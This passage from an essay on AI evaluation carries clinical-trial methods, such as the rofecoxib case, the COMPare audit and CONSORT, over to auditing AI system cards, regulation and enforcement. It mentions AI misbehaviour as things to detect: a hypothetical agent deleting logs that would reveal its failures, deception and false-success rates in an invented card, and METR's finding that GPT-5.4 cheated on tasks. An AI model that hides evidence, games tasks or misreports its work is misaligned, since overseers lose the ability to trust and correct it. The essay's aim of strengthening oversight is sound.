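A larger exploratory specification curve varies nine choices, which gives 384 versions of the analysis. The scaffold with a critic significantly improves safety in 74.2% of them, but lowered it by 0.8 points in the primary analysis. The versions shouldn't be counted as votes against the primary result, because they reuse the same data and their number depends on how finely the analyst divides each choice. For example, if ten versions use a faulty judge and two use human readers, ten of the twelve will agree on the wrong answer.

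The list of versions therefore belongs in the plan. Gringras registered between 1,000 and 2,000 versions and disclosed that he ran far fewer. Analysts can also test the curve as a whole by shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing every version each time. This shows how often chance alone would produce a curve as extreme as the real one.

A curve is most useful as a check on the primary result. It shouldn't replace that result, and it can't establish whether a model is safe. If the company's agent passes only when refusals count as honest, the report should include this next to the verdict.

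### Warnings that should stop a release

Clinical trials have different rules for unexpected harms and unexpected benefits. Investigators record adverse events whether or not the plan names them as endpoints. In the United States, a drug company normally has 15 days to report a serious, unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused, and 7 if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. Many large trials also have an independent board that reviews results by group during the trial. These boards usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

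A drug can succeed on its primary endpoint while another measure suggests harm, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib. In 2000 Claire Bombardier and colleagues published VIGOR, a trial that compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients with arthritis. Rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and gut problems, which was the primary endpoint. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. One explanation was that naproxen protected the heart, which would have made rofecoxib look harmful by comparison.

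That explanation was plausible, but VIGOR couldn't test it because it had no placebo group. A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In two groups of nearly equal size, 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after the first warning.

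AI developers can usually test a comforting explanation much faster. Suppose a company's agent passes the persistence test, but in 4 of its 3,400 tasks it deletes the log that would have revealed its failure. The old agent never did this. The difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13), but someone can confirm the deletions by reading the four transcripts. At a million tasks a day, the same rate would mean about 1,200 deleted logs. The company should hold the release while it investigates, even though the agent passed its primary test.

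A secondary warning should stop a release if the harm would be severe or hard to reverse and the evidence for it is credible. If evaluators expect a harm, the plan can set a limit that blocks release when exceeded, regardless of the primary result. If the harm is unexpected, a single confirmed case can justify a hold, because the evaluators don't yet know how common it is. A milder warning, such as a small rise in exaggerated progress reports, may only require the company to narrow its claim and publish the result. The cell culture result in the laboratory trial would have been a good reason to run a larger trial, but weak grounds by itself for blocking a model, because it concerns one skill and the effect is uncertain.

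Developers may object that an evaluation with enough secondary metrics will almost always produce an alarming result, so no model would ever ship. This objection is fair against a permanent ban based on a single uncorrected result, but much weaker against a short hold and a second test on fresh tasks, which will remove most false alarms. More data can show that a warning based on a p-value was a false alarm, but if the warning is based on a confirmed transcript, more data can show only that the behaviour is rare, not that it never happened.

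Before it runs the second test, the company should decide what result would end the hold. If it can tolerate at most one deleted log in 10,000 tasks, it needs about 30,000 new tasks with no deleted logs. If it retrains the agent to stop the behaviour, it also has to repeat the primary test, because it no longer plans to release the version that passed.

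## Checking a published report against its plan

A table of planned endpoints helps readers only if it lists all of them, and readers can't check that from the report alone. Someone has to compare the report with the plan line by line. Medical researchers have done this many times, and in one audit they also asked the journals for corrections.

### The COMPare audit

Between 19 October and 30 November 2015, the COMPare team (Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford University) collected every randomised trial published in five leading medical journals. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If they found none, they used the last version of the register entry from before that date. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and for any unplanned ones. A second researcher checked the work, followed by a senior academic. Each trial took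 between one and seven hours.

Not counting declared changes, there were 756 discrepancies between plan and report in 67 trials. Authors had dropped or demoted 23 primary outcomes, failed to report 368 secondary outcomes as planned, and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. They declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
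|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 27 of 28 | 190 of 404 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 141 of 218 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 78 of 111 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 15 of 49 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 26 of 36 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 450 of 818 (55%) | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

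The figures for *Annals* and the *BMJ* are based on very few trials. *NEJM* did best on primary outcomes but published no letters, so a journal's willingness to print criticism is a poor guide to how well it reports trials.

In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), the team found at least one discrepancy that needed correcting, and wrote to the journal about each of these trials. The letters listed the discrepancies and didn't discuss motives. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a letter, then took 150 days on average to publish it. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction, in the *BMJ*.

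The team published its coding sheets so that trialists and editors could look for mistakes. They found two, both where the paper had described an outcome in very different words from the plan. Two errors in 756 is a very low error rate, but the true number may be higher because only 20 of the 58 trial teams replied.

### Which objections hold

In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed the trialists' replies. Eight teams acknowledged a specific discrepancy, most with caveats. Three others conceded only that they should have updated the register afterwards, which would have hidden the change instead of declaring it.

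One team had measured depression and anxiety at several times over two years, and objected that COMPare exaggerated the amount of switching by counting every time point as a separate outcome. Goldacre and colleagues answered that each time point is an outcome under CONSORT and that the team had fixed none of them before the trial, which made 21 new outcomes. COMPare was right to check time points individually, because a result can depend on them, as it did in the transfusion trial that Kahan and Jairath re-analysed. But the team's objection to the total had some merit, because its failure to register a schedule accounted for 21 of the 365 additions, although its paper reported all the time points. The share of trials with a discrepancy is a safer figure for comparing audits, though it counts a trial with one discrepancy the same as a trial with 21.

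Time points also caused a dispute with NEJM. Its editors sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. COMPare was clearly right in one case, where the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. In another, the register promised a measurement of the virus "up to 8 weeks", the paper gave results for weeks 2 and 4, and COMPare marked the outcome as unreported. That register entry was vague enough that the editors' reading was not absurd.

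Some trialists defended changes to their outcomes by citing a later analysis plan. The PATHWAY-2 investigators, who tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, wrote that they had followed a plan published before anyone unblinded the data. This is a good defence against a charge of bias, but it doesn't excuse leaving the change out of the paper. The trial's register entry also listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither list matched the June protocol.

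The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong. COMPare agreed that investigators may change outcomes and asked only that they disclose the change. Other critics argued that the discrepancies didn't affect the main results, which is probably true of many of the 756 discrepancies. COMPare didn't try to separate the serious ones from the rest, so the 87% doesn't measure how many trials misled anyone. But readers can judge whether a change was trivial only if the paper mentions it.

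The appeal to trust is weaker. The PATHWAY-2 investigators said they had no vested interests, and NEJM said it relied on the judgement of its reviewers and editors. But researchers can choose a flattering analysis without any vested interest, as Gelman and Loken argued, and readers cannot inspect an editor's judgement.

*NEJM* and *JAMA* also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but authors added an average of more than five unplanned outcomes per trial. One team blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, in a paper that included 16 unplanned ones.

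NEJM added that any interested reader could compare the paper with the plan. The comparison takes hours and is possible only if the plan is public. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol that predated the trial. *Annals* preferred protocols to registers, but none of its five trials had such a protocol. When COMPare requested a protocol that was promised in one paper, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential, and *Annals* corrected the paper's statement that it would be shared.

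Journals may cause some of the additions. Hopewell, Witt and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, surveyed researchers who had published trials in 18 leading journals. Of the 258 who answered, only 3% said that editors or reviewers had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, but 36% had been asked for additional analyses. Most of those asked agreed, about half of them mainly to avoid rejection. In 77% of these cases, the published paper didn't say that the analyses were unplanned. Only 29% of the researchers contacted took part, so the percentages are rough. Still, an undeclared new outcome is sometimes the reviewer's idea, so an auditor shouldn't infer a motive from it.

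### Other audits and the 2025 guideline

COMPare's results are in line with earlier research. In 2015 Christopher Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that had compared planned and published outcomes. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 17% to 45%. Eight studies also examined the effect on statistical significance, and found that the switch favoured a significant result in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see the omitted results.

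COMPare's comparable figure is 13 of 67 trials, or 19%. Goldacre and colleagues hadn't planned to report it, but added it at the end of the study to allow a comparison with the review. They also added a count of public protocols, and they declared both additions. They concluded that they had found fewer discrepancies than earlier researchers. The comparison slightly favors the journals, because the 19% covers only trials with a missing primary outcome, while the review also counted primary outcomes that authors had demoted, added or measured at another time.

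Later audits don't show a clear improvement. Holst and colleagues found a rate of 55% in German trials, much higher than 31%, but this includes many minor changes. Their rate for more serious changes, 23%, is closer to the older results.

COMPare used the 2010 edition of CONSORT, and the 2025 edition addresses some of the objections. Authors now have to say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, so a confidential protocol no longer satisfies the guideline. They have to give the time point of each outcome along with its other elements, which should settle most arguments about what counts as a separate outcome. They also have to report important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, and give reasons. Because the requirement covers only "important" changes, authors have some room to omit trivial ones, but they cannot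 add outcomes without reporting them. Journals still have to check that authors comply.

### The same audit on a system card

An auditor can apply COMPare's method to a system card with few alterations.

1. Save a copy of the card on the day it appears. OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's scores within hours.
2. Find the earliest dated plan and every later version. Audit against the last version from before the first run, and keep the others.
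3. List the planned endpoints, one per row. Write down the metric, the model version, the tasks, the conditions, the time point and whether the endpoint is primary. Copy the decision rule as well.
4. Search the card, its appendices and any linked pages for each endpoint. Mark it as reported, missing or changed, then add a row for every new endpoint. Allow for different wording.
5. Wherever the card departs from the plan, look for a declaration and a reason. A declared change counts as correct reporting.
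6. Ask a second person to repeat the work without seeing the first set of marks, and settle the disagreements.
7. Send the sheet to the developer, and set a deadline for a reply. Publish the sheet, the letter and the reply together, and correct any mistakes openly.

Some plans will be too vague to audit. If an endpoint is just "deception on agentic tasks", almost any result matches it. The auditor should mark such an endpoint as unclear and report that as a fault in the plan, not in the card. Similarly, COMPare recommended that when a register entry is vague, the trial report should state that the authors hadn't specified the outcome properly.

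A long system card will also take more work to check than a trial. The trials in COMPare had about 14 planned outcomes each, while a card that covers biology, cybersecurity and deception could easily have 100. At COMPare's pace, one auditor would need between one and six working days to check that many.

### A card with eight planned metrics

Suppose the company from the deception example releases another agent. The company registered a plan on 3 March, began testing on 10 March, registered an amended plan on 28 March and published the card on 20 April. The amended plan replaces the persistence rate with the judge rate as the primary endpoint. The auditor checks the card against the 3 March plan, which lists eight endpoints and allows the persistence rate to rise by up to 1 percentage point. The numbers are invented.

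| Planned endpoint | What the card contains | Mark | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence rate (primary) | 2.0% for the old agent and 2.6% for the new one, in an appendix | Changed: no longer primary | No |
| Judge rate | 10.0% and 8.4%, as the headline result | Changed: now primary | No |
| Human rate | 7.0% and 6.9% | Reported | |
| Mean severity | 0.9 and 0.8 | Reported | |
| False-success rate | Nothing | Missing | No |
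| Refusal rate of both agents | The new agent's rate only | Changed: no comparison | No |
| Deception by the end of a 20-turn conversation | Deception in the first 5 turns | Changed: time point | No |
| Deleted logs in 3,400 tasks | Deleted logs in 30,000 tasks, because the company wanted a more precise estimate | Changed: more tasks | Yes |
| Not planned | Rate of "costly deception" | New | No |
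| Not planned | Users' trust ratings, labelled exploratory | New | Yes |

The company reported seven of its eight planned metrics in some form, but only three correctly: the human rate, mean severity and the deleted logs, for which it declared the change. It also added one metric without declaring it.

The demoted primary endpoint matters most. With 3,400 tasks per agent, the upper 95% limit on the increase in the persistence rate is about 1.2 points, above the 1-point margin. The new agent therefore failed its primary test, but the card doesn't report this failure.

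The company might reply that the card matches its registered plan, meaning the one from 28 March. That is the PATHWAY-2 defence, and it depends on whether the people who amended the plan had seen the results. If they hadn't, the judge rate could be a legitimate primary endpoint, although the card should have declared the change. If they had, the persistence rate remains primary. The auditor can't tell from the dates, so the letter should ask:

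> Your card of 20 April differs from the plan you registered on 3 March. The persistence rate is the primary endpoint in the plan, but the card leads with the judge rate and puts the persistence rate in an appendix. The card omits the false-success rate and the old agent's refusal rate. It reports deception after 5 turns instead of 20, and adds a rate of "costly deception" that is not in the plan. We found no explanation of these changes. Had the people who amended the plan on 28 March seen results for either agent? We ask you to correct the card or tell us where it declares the changes. We have attached our full comparison.

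Like COMPare, the letter gives no opinion on motives. Unlike COMPare, the auditor should also publish a separate judgement of how much each discrepancy matters, because readers will otherwise treat six undeclared discrepancies as equally serious. The old agent's missing refusal rate may be an oversight, and the company can fix it by reporting one number. The missing false-success rate is more worrying, because that rate had risen in the company's previous agent.

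Most developers haven't published a plan, so an auditor can't check their reports against one. The auditor can instead compare the card with the developer's previous card and its safety policy, and list the tests, settings and thresholds that have disappeared or changed. This comparison would have revealed the saturated biology tests that Anthropic left out of the Opus 4.6 card. It shows whether the developer was consistent, but the auditor still can't tell from it whether the developer chose its metrics before seeing the results.

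### What outsiders can check today

Even without plans, auditors can check how fully a card describes its tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the grading, the margin of error and the scores of human experts. An auditor gives each criterion one point, half a point or none. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to a trusted third party and print that party's statement in the card.

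One criterion comes close to preregistration. It requires the developer to state in the card what evidence would have changed its conclusion about risk, and whether it registered this beforehand. In the standard's hypothetical example, a developer sends British and American government institutes a list of five warning signs before testing and says that any three would raise the model's risk rating.

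To get full credit on this STREAM criterion, a developer has to say whether it registered its interpretation, so an honest "no" seems to earn as much as a "yes". STREAM also generally leaves the choice of metric to the evaluators, and an auditor applies it only to the tests that appear in the card. A developer could therefore get a perfect score after leaving out its worst test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports appeared in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately, and all three authors then settled the differences. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them, as anyone checking a report against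 its plan should.

Of the 23 criteria that applied, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. No report described concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to judge more flexibly, and suggest registering an indicative set of warning results that the developer can later revise. The three reports are old and were among the most detailed of their time, so these findings are weak evidence about current cards.

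Reed and colleagues also show that a small difference in method can hide a gap between two models. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the earlier model o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of a practical virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. This wasn't outcome switching, because SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report. But if OpenAI had registered the harder version and had reported the same results, an auditor would have marked the endpoint as changed.

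Results outside system cards are documented even more thinly. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. The database has a field for a link to a preregistration, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks, so a reader can't follow a score back to a plan. Some plans may still have been registered. The database draws on sources that describe benchmarks and test runs rather than plans, so someone would probably have to add the link by hand.

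The same database shows why an outside check would be useful. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. Different settings may explain some of the differences, but developers and other evaluators rarely publish enough of their settings for a reader to tell. Reuel and colleagues display such gaps without grading anyone, because they want to make reporting choices visible rather than enforce a standard.

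Official guidance also leaves out timing. Canada's innovation department (ISED) published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by members of the international network of AI institutes. The department asks evaluators to explain why they chose their metrics, give confidence intervals and disclose conflicts of interest, but it doesn't ask when they chose the metrics. The omission is odd because the network's own glossary calls preregistration best practice.

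OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) comes slightly closer. For comparisons between models, it recommends that evaluators choose the surrounding software in advance, but not that they register the metric. It also contains two good examples of changes that an auditor would mark as declared. Both involve METR, which measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. For GPT-5.4, METR's first estimate was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

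### What the law requires in advance

California and the European Union both require some developers to write down their approach to risk before they release a model, but neither requires a primary endpoint for each evaluation.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Auditors therefore get dated documents and a reason for each material change, which is more than COMPare had for most clinical trials.

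The law also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report includes summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. But the developer writes these summaries after the tests and can satisfy the law without listing the metrics it planned to use. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from its framework.

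The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers who sign it write a framework with criteria for acceptable risk and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. They publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could therefore compare the framework with the report, but the public usually couldn't.

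The code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. The code could become useful to auditors because signatories accept that they will often need to use at least the state of the art in assessing risk. If registered plans became normal among good evaluators, the AI Office could argue that a signatory without one falls short of the state of the art.

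### Who could enforce a plan

All five journals in COMPare were on CONSORT's list of 585 endorsers. When Goldacre and colleagues pointed out breaches, NEJM replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". Readers therefore can't take endorsement alone as evidence that anyone compares reports with plans. Endorsement may still have some effect, which COMPare couldn't rule out because it had no comparison group of journals that hadn't endorsed the guideline.

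An AI company's promise to follow STREAM or to register its evaluations would have the same weakness. Goldacre and colleagues suggested that CONSORT distinguish journals that endorse its guideline from journals that enforce it, or accredit journals that pass a check. Organizations that set AI reporting standards could do this from the start by listing a developer only after an auditor has compared one of its cards with a plan.

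COMPare also suggests that the publisher of a report shouldn't be the one enforcing its plan. Editors who received a correction letter had to decide whether to print evidence of their own mistake. AI developers have an even stronger conflict of interest, because they run the tests, write the card and sell the model. Journals achieved more by refusing to consider unregistered trials, which is largely why registration became common. Asking for a registration number took almost no effort, whereas comparing outcomes took hours, and few journals seem to have done it thoroughly.

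Governments have the most power to withhold something a developer wants. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a system in which companies design and disclose their safety practices and public bodies verify the claims. It adds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer doesn't follow its own framework. A developer that wrote its primary metrics into the framework would therefore make them legally binding. But the same penalty gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and an auditor can't detect a switched metric if the plan didn't specify one. Regulators would need to require developers to list their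 endpoints, even if they allowed open changes to the list.

Outside evaluators and large customers could start checking reports against plans without waiting for a new law. An evaluator's contract with a developer could require a plan before testing starts and give the evaluator the right to publish the comparison even if the developer objects. Large customers could ask for the same comparison before they buy. The first audits would show how long the work takes and which parts of a plan people argue about.
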